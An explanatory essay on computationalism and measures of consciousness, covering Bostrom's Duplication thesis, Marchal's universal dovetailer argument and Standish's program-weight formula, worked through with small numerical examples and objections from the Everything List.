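# How theories of consciousness weight computations, and whether a single computation can be conscious

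## Computation, conscious states and what a weight is supposed to measure

Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for a conscious experience, whatever the machine is made of. Several philosophers, physicists and computer scientists who start from this view, or a similar one, attach a number to each conscious state. They call the number a weight or, more often, a "measure", and they calculate it from the computations that pass through the state, produce it or physically carry it out. Depending on the author, they use the weight to work out how likely people are to find themselves in a given state, what people should expect to experience next, or how much experience there is. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from using one number for all three purposes.

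### The artificial brain

The usual illustration of computationalism comes from Bruno Marchal. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) gives a version in which a patient has terminal brain cancer and the doctor proposes to replace the brain with a computer. The computer will run a program whose starting values come from the synapses of the old brain. A patient who doubts that this captures enough can ask for a simulation of every atom in the brain, or a quantum-mechanical simulation of every particle. Anyone who would say "yes" to the doctor at some level of detail has accepted computationalism.

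Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, breaks the view into three assumptions. The first is the "yes, doctor" assumption that some level of description exists at which a correct digital replacement would leave the patient's experience unchanged. Marchal thinks nobody can know which level that is, so the patient is always making a bet. The second is the Church thesis, in the form that all universal digital machines can compute the same functions and imitate one another exactly. The third is arithmetical realism, the claim that statements such as "1+1=2" are true independently of people and of the physical universe. Only the first assumption is about minds. The third matters later, when Marchal allows computations to exist without a physical machine to run them.

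Computationalism is popular but contested. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort fourteen objections by how much they would rule out. Some allow that digital machines could be conscious but deny that computation would make them so. Others, if correct, rule out conscious digital machines altogether. Most experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) favoured the view that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The theories of weight mostly assume that such systems are possible and address what follows from that.

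### Programs, runs and states

A program is a list of instructions. A run is one execution of it from a given starting point, and one program can have many runs, on the same machine at different times or on several machines at once. According to Gamez's *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, the program puts the computer into a starting state, the components interact according to the laws of physics, and the machine moves through a sequence of states that the program determines. A machine state is everything in memory at one step, plus the point that execution has reached. A universal machine can run any program that any other computer can run. Ordinary laptops are universal if one ignores their limited memory.

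It is harder to say when two physical processes carry out the same computation. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different methods, and Campero and colleagues point out that a computationalist has to decide whether consciousness depends only on the result or also on the method. Gamez doubts that there are objective facts about computation at all. In his example, someone who wants to know when the planets will align can calculate the date on a laptop, set up a clockwork model, or watch the planets. If the laptop is computing, so is the solar system, yet nothing in the solar system changed when someone began to use it that way.

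*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) answers this sort of worry with a stricter rule. A physical system implements a computation only if its states track the computational states across the whole range of inputs and disturbances, including those that never occur, so matching one recorded run after the fact is not enough. For consciousness, the paper also requires the states to be real causal divisions in the system rather than groupings chosen by an observer. Any theory that weights a mind by counting computations needs some rule of this kind, because otherwise it has no definite set of computations to count.

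A conscious state is the complete state of a mind at one moment, described as a state of a computation. Many authors prefer the term "observer-moment", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory* as a brief time-segment of an observer. He doesn't specify how long a segment is, but requires all segments to be the same length. He adds that length should perhaps be measured in subjective time, in which case a simulated mind would have more observer-moments per second on a faster computer.

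One conscious state can be part of many computations. One program might simulate a woman in a quiet room where the telephone rings at step 1,001. A second program is the same except that the telephone rings at step 1,002, in a third it rings at step 1,003, and so on without end. All these programs take the woman through the same states for the first thousand steps, so she could not tell from her experience at step 1,000 which program she is in. The full memory of the computers differs because the programs differ, but the part that describes her mind and what has reached it so far is the same.

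Standish writes that for every program that produces someone's present conscious state, infinitely many others produce the same history up to now and then diverge, so nobody can tell which program they are. He concludes that a person is made up of all the computations that share this history. Someone could accept that the programs share a history but hold that a person belongs to one particular run and cannot find out which. A weight that adds up programs would then measure the person's ignorance of which run is theirs, and it would have no bearing on what the person is made of.

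### Types, tokens and random samples

Forty copies of *War and Peace* in a shop are all copies of one novel. The novel is a type, and each copy is a token of it. Liebesman applies the same distinction to mental states in *Types and Tokens*, where pain is a type and one patient's pain after one operation is a token. A conscious state that occurs in several runs is likewise one type, but whether it is also several experiences is disputed.

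Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that if two brains, or two computers running the same mind-program from the same starting point, go through identical states, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike. He calls this thesis Duplication. Under the rival thesis, Unification, there is one experience with two physical bases. Bostrom's ethical argument for Duplication is that if Unification were true, making an exact copy of a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, so there would be no reason, at least on hedonistic grounds, not to make the copy. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, takes a view that fits Unification. He holds that a person with an exact duplicate has both bodies and will experience waking up in each.

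Bostrom's second argument concerns evidence and relies on an assumption used throughout the subject, which he calls the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. Under this assumption, one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments in some reference class, the set of moments one might be in for all one knows. *Observation Selection Theory* illustrates this with Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and he forgets everything almost at once. He should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in Room 1, since twice as many of his moments occur there.

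Suppose the universe is infinite and contains every possible human experience somewhere. Astronomers here measure the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, while an observer elsewhere reads 3.1 because of a fault or a hallucination. If the true value is 2.7, readings of 2.7 vastly outnumber readings of 3.1, so a randomly sampled reading will almost certainly be 2.7. This reasoning depends on counting tokens, the separate occurrences of each experience. Unification requires counting types instead, so each exact experience occurs once whichever temperature is the true one. The reading is then no longer evidence for either temperature, and learning from observation would need some other justification.

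Bruno Marchal (2008), replying to Bostrom's argument on a mailing list, dismissed its ethical half as "wishful thinking". He attaches experience to types of computation, so he cannot count physical copies. He can still assign weights, because on his account experiences occur relative to infinitely many computations, and some histories are more common among these than others. A theory can therefore reject Duplication and keep weights, as long as the weights are not counts of experiences.

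Dividing probability equally among copies does not always make sense either. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), the physicist Markus Müller asks what one should expect after a procedure that makes infinitely many copies, each a little less like the original than the one before. Equal probabilities over an infinite list cannot sum to one, and the list has no obvious cutoff, so one solution is to weight the copies unequally.

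### Three meanings of weight

The programmer Hal Finney, who regularly contributed to the Everything List mailing list, where people debated many of these ideas, used weight in the sampling sense. He thought higher-weight states are more likely to be experienced, and that a theory of weight is useful because it predicts that we "should find ourselves as entities with a relatively high measure". In *Law without law* (2017), Müller instead postulates that an observer who is in state x now has a definite chance of being in state y next. Bostrom's paper on duplicated brains is about the amount of experience.

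Two running copies are enough to separate the three. Take a world with two computers, one running Ann's mind and the other Bob's. At noon Ann's program is in a certain state, and the program fixes the state that follows. Then someone starts a second run of Ann's program in exact step with the first, and later does the same for Bob. If every token counts equally and Duplication is true, the numbers are these:

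| Runs at noon | Chance that a random conscious state is Ann's | Chance that Ann's next state follows | Amount of Ann's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Ann, one of Bob | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of Ann, one of Bob | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Two of Ann, two of Bob | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

Copying Ann doubles the amount of her experience and makes a randomly chosen state more likely to be hers, but it gives her no reason to expect anything different in the next moment. If Bob is copied too, the chance that the state is Ann's returns to 1/2, because it depends on her share of all the states, while the amount of her experience stays doubled. Under Unification, the values in the table would be the same in every row.

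The difference also shows up in symbols. Write p(x) for the chance of being in state x at all, and p(x|y) for the chance that x comes next for someone now in y. In a 2005 post to the list, *Many Pasts?*, Standish relates them by

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y),

where the sum runs over every state y that can come before x. Now let z be a moment from yesterday. As a member of the class of all moments, z has a positive chance p(z). As a candidate for what happens next it has none: p(z|y) = 0. Standish had earlier put the quarrel between supporters of the two quantities down to different reference classes. One side samples from all the moments of a life and the other from the moments that could directly follow the present one, so each is answering its own question.

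*Copies Count* (Finney, 2005) imagines a teleporter that sends one copy of a traveller to Washington and another to Moscow. An hour later, someone replaces the Moscow copy with ten copies running in lockstep, and all ten experience an event E. What probability should the traveller, before leaving, assign to experiencing E? Reasoning one step at a time gives 1/2, because the traveller has an even chance of arriving in Moscow and E is then certain. Counting the states that exist after the hour gives 10/11. Finney was unsure which answer to prefer. Several theories define the chance of a next state as its "relative weight", the later weight divided by the earlier one, but this does not settle the question, because the result for Moscow is 10 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

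Youness Ayaita, another contributor to the list, thought the whole dispute rested on a misleading picture, in which a self jumps from one observer-moment to another and a lottery decides where it lands. Ayaita preferred to choose the class of moments according to the question being asked. For "What will I experience next?", the class contains moments that include a memory of having just asked the question. For "Who am I?", asked by someone who wakes after an accident with no memory, it contains moments of people in that condition. The weights suited to the first question are of no use for the second. This seems right, but it leaves open how to weigh the moments within a class, which the theories of weight try to explain.

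### Weight and existence

A weight does not normally determine whether a state is conscious. Standish defines his weights over sets of programs and gets weights for observer-moments only "when suitably restricted to conscious programs", so something other than the weight has to determine which programs are conscious. Bostrom first supposes that each of his two brains would have an experience if the other did not exist, then asks how much experience the pair has. Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2026), a set of lecture slides with the same title as his earlier paper, covers what an observer should expect to observe and expressly leaves out the felt quality of experience and the hard problem of consciousness.

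A weight that measures the amount of experience comes closest to also telling us whether there is any experience. Bostrom describes a computer with unreliable parts that happens, by luck, to go through all the right steps. It seems arbitrary to pick an exact degree of unreliability at which experience vanishes, so he suggests that the quantity falls off smoothly. Such a machine might support 0.85 of a mind, without the experience feeling any fainter. If the parts behave purely at random, the quantity is zero, which means there is no experience. A probability of zero doesn't rule out experience in the same way, because events with zero probability can still happen. For example, if points have no size, a dart that hits a board had zero chance of hitting the exact point it hit.

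It matters what a weight measures because, in several of the theories, a state gets its weight from a great many computations. Suppose that no other run passes through the same states as a given run. Marchal remarks in passing that finite computations arguably have measure zero, and that only complete, infinite histories can carry the weight. But the patient who said "yes, doctor" agreed to one program on one machine, and computationalism was supposed to guarantee that this would be enough. If weight is the amount of experience, a run with no weight has no experience, and the guarantee fails. If weight is some kind of chance, a run with no weight could still be conscious, but then it is unclear what we learn about consciousness from the weight.

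## From copying a person to weighing all programs: Marchal's universal dovetailer argument

Marchal's universal dovetailer argument starts with a traveller in a teleporter and ends with the claim that the laws of physics must follow from a weighting of computations. In the 2004 version, the first seven of the eight steps assume a physical universe large enough to run an endless computation. The eighth, which is about recordings, is meant to remove that assumption.

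Marchal's three assumptions support different steps of the argument. The first six steps rely on the "yes, doctor" assumption, that a digital replacement at some level of detail would go unnoticed. The Church thesis, also called the Church–Turing thesis, matters at the seventh step, where it guarantees that a machine running every program in one programming language covers everything any other computer could compute. Arithmetical realism matters mostly at step 8. It makes it true or false that a program reaches a given state even if nobody ever runs it. Wei Dai, another contributor to the Everything List, remarked that this is a very specific kind of computationalism. That seems fair, since plenty of people who think a digital brain could be conscious have no opinion about arithmetical realism. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) treats the assumptions as hypotheses and declines to defend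 them. He accepts that a convinced materialist can read the argument as a refutation of them.

### Teleporting and copying a person

In step 1, a scanner in Brussels records a traveller's body in enough detail to satisfy the "yes, doctor" assumption and then destroys it. A radio signal carries the description to Helsinki, where a machine builds a new body from local material. Someone who would survive getting an artificial brain should survive this too, because distance is the only important difference. Marchal concludes that the traveller arrives with all their old beliefs and a new belief that they are in Helsinki.

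In step 2, the machine in Helsinki waits a year before it builds the body. Marchal uses this delay to separate two points of view. The first-person view is what the traveller writes in a diary that goes through the scanner with them, and the third-person view is what an observer outside the teleporter writes. If the arrival booth has no windows, the traveller cannot notice the delay, so their diary reads just as it did in step 1, while the observer's diary records a year's wait.

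In step 3, the signal goes to both Washington and Moscow, and a body is built in each city. This needs no new assumption. If the traveller's state is the state of a digital machine, its description can be copied like any other file, and the traveller survives in each city for the same reason as in Helsinki. Marchal then asks the traveller, still in Brussels, what the diary will say afterwards. Answering either "Washington" or "Moscow" will be wrong in one of the two diaries. "Both" will be wrong in each diary, since neither copy will feel that it is in two cities, and "nowhere" contradicts the assumption of survival. The observer can predict the whole procedure, but the traveller cannot predict with certainty what they will experience. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy and gives each city a probability of 1/2.

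Marchal once asked a critic to imagine going through the duplication 16 times. There would be 65,536 (2¹⁶) people, each wearing a T-shirt listing the cities they had passed through. A few would find a recognisable pattern, such as the opening binary digits of pi, but most would find no rule. Their records would look like the results of 16 coin tosses, even though the procedure involves no chance.

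Step 4 delays the reconstruction in Moscow but not in Washington. Since the traveller cannot notice a delay, Marchal concludes that it does not change their uncertainty. If the chance of each city was 1/2 in step 3, it is still 1/2. In an earlier 15-step version of the argument, *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, Marchal (2000) pointed out that the machine in Moscow was the traveller's only reason to doubt that they would arrive in Washington, even though nothing that happens in Moscow affects the person who arrives in Washington.

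In step 5 the scanner leaves the original alive in Brussels, and a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. Marchal treats this as a duplication to Brussels and Amsterdam in which the Brussels "copy" appears with no delay, so the traveller is as likely to find themselves in Amsterdam as in Brussels. He admits that this is counterintuitive, since in Brussels someone has only taken a very precise picture. But if the traveller was certain of staying in Brussels, the person in Amsterdam will know that this was a mistake. Under the philosopher Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, a person continues as whichever later person is most closely related to them. Marchal's conclusion conflicts with versions of the theory that measure closeness in space and time.

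Step 6 replaces the rebuilt bodies with simulations. A computer runs the traveller's mind along with enough of Washington or Moscow to supply the mind's sensory input. The "yes, doctor" assumption already implies that a computer can run the mind, and a better simulation of the city fools the traveller for longer. Marchal concludes that the traveller's uncertainty is the same whether the copies are physical or virtual.

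### Running every program

Step 7 introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every program on every input by doing a little of each in turn. It can't wait for one program to finish before starting the next, because some programs never stop. For example, a small dovetailer might run three programs: A adds 2 and 3 and stops, B counts upwards forever, and C simulates a woman named Ann. The first five turns below follow the order Standish gives. After that, the dovetailer alternates between B and C, which are still running.

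| Turn | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 2 and 3 | | |
| 2 | | Counts 1 | |
| 3 | Outputs 5 and stops | | |
| 4 | | Counts 2 | |
| 5 | | | Ann's first state |
| 6 | | Counts 3 | |
| 7 | | | Ann's second state |
| 8 | | Counts 4 | |
| 9 | | | Ann's third state |
| 10 | | Counts 5 | |

A machine that ran the programs one after another would get stuck on B and never reach Ann. A real dovetailer also keeps adding new programs and runs each one on every input. Marchal writes P<sub>ij</sub>(n) for the first j steps of program i on input n. A machine can work through all the combinations of i, j and n in one list, so it reaches every step of every program after a finite time.

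It might seem simpler to remove the programs that never stop, but Marchal shows that no programming language can do this without losing something. Suppose that a language could express every computable function that gives an answer for all numbers, and no others. List its programs as P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, P<sub>3</sub> and so on. Now define a function g by running the nth program on the number n and adding 1:

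g(n) = P<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1.

This function is computable and always gives an answer, so some program in the list, say P<sub>k</sub>, must compute it. But then P<sub>k</sub>(k) = P<sub>k</sub>(k) + 1, which is impossible. In an ordinary language such as FORTRAN there is no contradiction, because the program for g runs for ever when given its own number. A language that can express everything computable must therefore include programs that never stop, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance.

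The dovetailer performs an immense amount of computation, but its program can be short. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, similarly argued that computing all the computable universes may take much less information than computing only ours, because nobody has to specify which one is ours.

By assumption, a digital machine can be in the same state as the brain of someone who is about to drop a pen, so the dovetailer eventually reaches that state. It does so infinitely often, because infinitely many programs pass through the state and because the dovetailer is itself one of the programs it runs. Marchal counts each occurrence as a virtual reconstitution of the person, like the simulated copies in step 6. In a message from 2001, he writes S<sub>n</sub> for the set of occurrences of the state S in the first n steps of the dovetailer. Since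 delays don't matter, the person's uncertainty ranges over the union of all these sets.

The person's next experience thus depends on all the computations in the dovetailer that go through their present state. The pen falls in some of them and turns into a bird in others. If people can rely on pens to fall, the computations in which pens fall must somehow have most of the weight. Marchal concludes that physics, as the science of predicting observations, reduces to a weighting of computational histories as observers see them from the inside. He distinguishes physics in this sense from geography. The moon's existence, for instance, is not a physical law, since other observers could find themselves without a moon.

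The seventh step requires a stronger assumption than the first six. Every copy in the teleporter came from a scan of the traveller, but the dovetailer reaches the state of the person with the pen without a scan. Someone who thinks survival requires a causal link between the old brain and the new one can accept all the teleporters and still deny that the dovetailer contains any continuation of that person. Under Marchal's reading of computationalism, the state itself is sufficient, so no causal link is needed. This is one of the places where his version is stricter than what the patient agreed to in the doctor's office.

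### A universe large enough

Marchal needs the dovetailer to run at this stage because steps 1 to 6 are about copies that actually come into existence. If the machine in Moscow never builds a body, the traveller has no reason to doubt that they will arrive in Washington. Likewise, a dovetailer that exists only as an idea gives nobody a reason to doubt that the pen will fall. In the 2000 version, Marchal therefore temporarily assumes that there is a concrete universe and that a dovetailer is running in it. In the 2004 version, he supposes that the universe keeps expanding and is "robust" enough for a dovetailer to run for ever.

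Standish points out that anyone could write a dovetailer for a present-day computer, but it would complete only a small first part of its work. The universe might run down before the dovetailer started any conscious program. In that case, conscious beings would exist only where physical brains or computers ran the right programs directly, and the physical world would help determine which experiences occur. Standish also proposes a weaker condition than Marchal's. The universe need only last long enough for the dovetailer to run the programs for every experience a human could have in a lifetime, which would require an immense universe but not necessarily an infinite one. He expects that stopping the dovetailer there would change the weights slightly.

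*Amoeba's Secret openly available under CC-BY license* (Standish, 2023) announced the free English edition of Marchal's book. In the long discussion that followed, John Clark, one of Marchal's most persistent critics on the list, objected that computation requires matter and energy, and that too much information in one region of space would collapse into a black hole. The point about matter doesn't affect step 7, since Marchal has granted a physical machine. The limit on information is more relevant, because a dovetailer's memory grows without end and the universe would have to keep supplying it with new space and usable energy. Marchal doesn't argue that our universe would do this, but he considers it ad hoc to avoid his conclusion by supposing that the universe is too small, and he tries to rule out that reply in step 8.

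### Does "which copy will I be?" have an answer?

Step 3 has drawn more criticism on the list than any other step. Resch (2019), in *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA*, defended it by comparing it with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In that interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches, and every possible result occurs in some branch. The physicist Sean Carroll explains that someone who knew everything about such a universe could predict all the branches, but the people inside it would still see events that seem random.

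Clark replied that the comparison fails. When the universe splits, each branch contains only one version of the person, so it is obvious afterwards whom the question was addressed to and which answer was correct. After Marchal's duplication, two people have an equal claim to be "you", so nobody can say even afterwards which answer was correct. Marchal answered that Clark kept ignoring the difference between the first-person and third-person views.

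Clark's contrast depends on someone being able to meet both copies. Each copy finds a single city in its diary, just as an observer in a branch finds a single result, and it is hard to see why it should matter that the copies in Washington and Moscow can telephone each other. But this similarity doesn't show that either case involves a real probability. In the discussion of Marchal's book, Bruce Kellett, another contributor, denied that any deterministic theory, including many-worlds, can produce intrinsic randomness. The forum post *Duplication versus probability* raises a similar doubt, but it also notes that chairs are stable and people don't pass through walls, as one would expect if the weights of quantum branches were probabilities.

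The diaries show that no confident prediction will be right in both cities, but not that there is a fact, unknown to the traveller in Brussels, about which city is coming. Standish, who accepts the argument, says the question of which future person is the real one is ill-posed. Marchal (2019) similarly says in *Superdeterminism in comics* that it makes no sense to ask which quantum branch one is on, because one is always on many at once. If so, "uncertainty" is a slightly misleading word for the traveller's situation, since there may be nothing left for them to find out.

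Perhaps the argument doesn't need such a fact. A traveller who has to pack one suitcase for both copies can plan for the weather in both cities without believing that one of them is really their destination. Marchal does need a rule for how much each continuation should count.

### Where the one half comes from

Marchal says he uses 1/2 "just to simplify the presentation". The two cities play the same role in step 3, so it would be strange to favour one. He adds that bets or repeated trials could justify the number if whole groups of people were duplicated together, because the members of each copied group could then compare results. But repetition supports the number less than it seems to. Of the 65,536 people in the example with 16 duplications, most have been to each city about equally often, but one has only been to Washington. Saying that the traveller will probably have a mixed record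 already assumes that all the copies count equally.

Ordinary physics doesn't supply the probability either. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which copies of an experimenter named Freya wake up in a blue room and a green room. Classical physics predicts everything an outside observer could check, but no outside observer can check what "Freya" will see, because the physics doesn't determine which copy the name refers to. Any probability of seeing green, from 0 to 1, is compatible with the predictions of classical mechanics.

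A further principle can fill the gap. The philosopher Adam Elga holds that people who know they are one of several subjectively identical copies should consider themselves equally likely to be any of them. Jones and Müller combine this with the assumption that it makes no difference to Freya's predictions if someone tells her which copy she is, as long as every copy is about to go through the same procedure. Suppose that a random process has outcome i with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and that this outcome leads to m<sub>i</sub> copies of Freya. If a large number N of Freyas go through it, about Np<sub>i</sub> of them get outcome i, which makes about Nm<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub> copies who see it. Elga's principle tells each Freya to divide this by the total number of copies, and the extra assumption carries the result over to a single Freya:

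P(i) ∝ m<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>.

For example, a machine turns Freya into two people if a fair coin comes up heads, and leaves her as one if it comes up tails. Her probability for heads is then 2/3, while a colleague whom nobody copies should say 1/2. The difference matters if everyone, including each copy, holds a ticket that costs 66 cents and pays a dollar on heads. If 100 laboratories run the experiment and 50 get heads, 100 copies of Freya gain 34 cents each and 50 Freyas who weren't copied lose 66 cents each, for a total gain of one dollar. The colleagues would lose 16 dollars in total. But if heads led to a million copies, Freya would have to be almost certain of heads before the toss, and some people will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises.

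In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that rationality never requires anyone to assign particular probabilities to purely self-locating questions, which are about who or where one is. She thinks that, for practical purposes, such probabilities only express the agent's goals. The traveller with the suitcase may pack equally for both cities because they care equally about both copies. She also rejects equal probabilities as an a priori requirement of rationality, partly because of Bertrand's paradox, in which different ways of choosing a line "at random" across a circle give different chances that it is longer than a certain length. Copying has the same problem, because one can divide the probability equally among cities, bodies or distinguishable experiences.

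Marchal's argument does not depend on the probability being 1/2, and he allows that the measure of uncertainty may not be a probability at all. But if Adlam is right, the person with the pen in step 7 faces infinitely many continuations, and rationality does not require any particular way of weighting them. It is then hard to see how physics could follow from the weighting.

### Delays and identical copies

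Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had written about computing all universes, objected to step 4 in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures* (2001). He argued that the probabilities of different futures, and therefore the traveller's expectations, might depend on when and where the reconstructions take place. He was also irritated that Marchal claimed a "rigorous proof" without a formal framework. Marchal defended the step by arguing that a doctor could keep the scan of a patient's brain in a drawer for a year and the patient would never notice.

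The patient can't notice the delay, so it doesn't change what the experience is like, but it may still change the chance of having that experience. Suppose a copy's weight halves with every year of delay. If the Moscow copy appears a year late, Washington has weight 1 and Moscow 1/2, so the chance of Washington is 2/3. Both diaries would read the same as before. This rule may be arbitrary, but computationalism alone doesn't exclude it. Marchal also needs the principle that differences a person cannot notice don't affect what that person should expect.

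Marchal himself ran into a problem with this principle. In the 2000 version, he imagines a duplication with ten virtual destinations, one simulating Washington and nine simulating Moscow in exactly the same way. If every copy counts, the chance of finding yourself in Washington is 1/10. But nobody in Moscow could tell whether there were nine simulations or only one, so the principle that allowed Marchal to ignore delays implies that he should ignore the extra copies too, which raises the chance of Washington to 1/2.

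If he accepts 1/2, the dovetailer argument implies that people would experience white noise all the time. If a brain has n inputs, each either on or off, the dovetailer contains a continuation for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of input. If all indistinguishable continuations count as one and every distinct pattern gets the same weight, each pattern is equally likely to come next. With only 20 inputs there are more than a million patterns, and hardly any of them look like a falling pen. Marchal concluded that either computationalism is false or this equal weighting is wrong, and he proposed weighting whole histories instead of single states.

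This doesn't completely remove the difficulty, because Marchal still has to say when two histories count as the same. A person who forgets which of two cities they visited can end up in the same state either way, so histories can merge as well as split. Marchal wrote that he had never managed to define the required weighting by intuition, and he turned to the logic of what machines can prove about themselves.

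## Defining the weight of a state by the programs that reach it

In the appendix to *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish proposed a formula for the weights that Marchal left undefined. The formula is short enough to work through by hand on a small example, which also shows its problems.

### Standish's formula

Standish starts with a universal machine and the set P of all its programs. For each number of steps k, he puts two programs in the same class if they carry out the same computation for their first k steps. He requires these steps to be "counterfactually equivalent", meaning that the programs' memories go through the same contents and would also have matched if the stored values had been different. For example, suppose one program applies "or" to two stored values and another applies "and". If both values are true, both programs get "true", but they would have got different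 results if only one value had been true, so Standish puts them in different classes.

He writes α<sub>jk</sub> for the jth class at step k. Every program belongs to exactly one class at each step, and the classes split into smaller ones as programs part ways. The weight of a class α is

μ(α) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup> u<sub>p</sub>(α).

The sum runs over every program p in P. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves a program's contribution. The factor u<sub>p</sub>(α) is 1 if p eventually emulates (exactly imitates) some program in α, and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 1 for every member of α and for any interpreter or dovetailer that runs one of them at some point.

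The power of two is the chance of producing a particular program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, which is 1/8 for a three-bit program. Standish uses a "prefix-free" machine, on which no program is the beginning of a longer one, so the machine can tell where a program ends and the chances of all the programs add up to no more than 1. The weight of a class is the chance that a program produced by coin tosses will eventually run a member of that class.

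Take a machine with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Programs 10 and 110 both simulate Ann when she is about to drop a pen, and the other two never do. Call this state S. Its weight is

μ(S) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

At the next step, the pen falls in program 10 and turns into a bird in program 110, so the fall has weight 1/4 and the bird has weight 1/8. Dividing each weight by their total, 3/8, gives relative weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If relative weights are chances, Ann should expect the pen to fall with probability 2/3.

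### Weights that do not add up

Standish accepts that the weights of all conscious states will generally add up to infinity. In the example, S has weight 3/8, the two states that follow it have 3/8 between them, and every later step adds another 3/8. These weights can't be converted into shares of an infinite total, so the formula doesn't give a probability of being in S rather than in another state at another time. Elsewhere in the paper, Standish writes that what we experience is a random draw from all the experiences in the dovetailer, and so will typically have a high weight, but his formula doesn't define such a draw.

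Standish relies instead on the relative weight of a state and its successor, which he calls "well defined". Each ratio is a definite number between 0 and 1, but the chances of all possible successors should also add up to 1. He doesn't check whether they do, though his definitions are sufficient to check it.

In the example they do, since 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. Let program 111 be a dovetailer that runs the other three. Standish notes that u<sub>p</sub> is 1 for every class when p is a universal dovetailer, so program 111 adds its full 1/8 to S, to the falling pen and to the bird.

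| | 111 never simulates Ann | 111 is a dovetailer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of S | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Weight of the falling pen | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Weight of the bird | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Relative weight of the falling pen | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Relative weight of the bird | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Sum of the relative weights | 1 | 5/4 |

The sum is too large because a dovetailer that runs one continuation also runs the other. In the same way, the chance that a library owns a novel by Tolstoy and the chance that it owns one by Dickens can add up to more than 1. Let D be the combined chance of all the dovetailers, and suppose that S has n possible continuations and that every other program follows just one of them. The relative weights then add up to

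1 + (n − 1)D/μ(S).

This is greater than 1 whenever there is a dovetailer and more than one possible continuation.

One repair is to divide each continuation's weight by the total weight of all the continuations, which gives the falling pen 3/5 and the bird 2/5. These add up to 1, but they are closer together than 2/3 and 1/3 because the dovetailer added the same amount to both. Another repair is to divide the dovetailer's 1/8 among the programs it runs, in proportion to their own chances. The weights become 3/7 for S, 2/7 for the falling pen and 1/7 for the bird, so the pen and the bird again have 2/3 and 1/3 of S's weight. This repair seems better, but it changes Standish's definition, and the dovetailer no longer affects what Ann should expect.

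### Choosing the machine

Standish argues that the weights are the same for every universal dovetailer and every reference machine. He writes the weight of a class as a sum over all the classes. Each term is the weight of one class, μ(α<sub>j</sub>), times a coefficient. The coefficient is the total probability of the programs in α<sub>j</sub> that emulate a member of the target class, divided by μ(α<sub>j</sub>). But μ(α<sub>j</sub>) then cancels, which leaves the original formula with its terms grouped. This equation is true on every machine, whatever the weights are, so it can't show that two machines give the same weights. The coefficients also depend on program lengths, which vary from machine to machine.

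A small change to the machine can change the weights. We can add a shortcut to the machine without a dovetailer, so that the input 1 runs the bird program and a 0 followed by any old program runs that program. All the old chances halve, and the bird program gains 1/2. State S now has weight 11/16, the falling pen 1/8 and the bird 9/16, so Ann should expect a bird with probability 9/11 instead of 1/3. The same shortcut works on a universal machine, which remains universal because it can still run every old program.

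A weaker claim is true because, as Schmidhuber points out, any universal machine can run another's programs if a suitable translator comes first. If the translator has c bits, changing machines can't shrink any weight by more than a factor of 2<sup>c</sup>, however long the history. This is useful when two weights differ enormously. If one continuation has a weight of about 2<sup>−1,000</sup> and another about 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, translators of 100 bits can't reverse their order. But they can easily change a chance of 1/3 to 9/11, and most everyday expectations are about chances of that kind.

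In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish had avoided choosing a machine by giving its role to the observer, who reads a string of bits and attaches a meaning to it. The weight of a meaning depends on how many bits the observer has to read to reach it. Different observers can therefore assign different weights, which Standish accepts. The 2016 formula uses a reference machine again, which brings back the problem of choosing one.

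### When two programs compute the same thing

Even on a fixed machine, it is hard to say which programs contain the same conscious state. In the earlier example of the woman in a quiet room, the telephone rings at step 1,001 in one program and at step 1,002 in another. Suppose each program checks a clock at every step to see whether the telephone should ring. If the clock had wrongly shown 1,001 at step 500, the telephone would have rung in the first program but not in the second. Standish's test therefore puts the programs in different classes from the start, although the woman's experience is the same in both for a thousand steps.

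A conscious state therefore usually corresponds to many classes. Standish says that the relevant classes are those that "support" a particular observer-moment, but he gives no rule for finding them. Adding their weights would count a dovetailer once for every class.

Marchal concedes that the equivalence relation between computations is "rather hard to define". In a 1999 message, Schmidhuber had criticised Marchal for saying that an observer belongs to infinitely many "sufficiently similar" computations, objecting that the phrase is vague and that making it precise takes extra information. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Standish's approach, because its weights depend on which programs count as similar.

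### Marchal's detour through logic

Marchal wrote in 2004 that nobody had precisely defined a measure of the traveller's uncertainty and that nobody ever would. In a 2001 message, Marchal told Schmidhuber that he was "at a billion miles" from isolating the right measure, if it exists.

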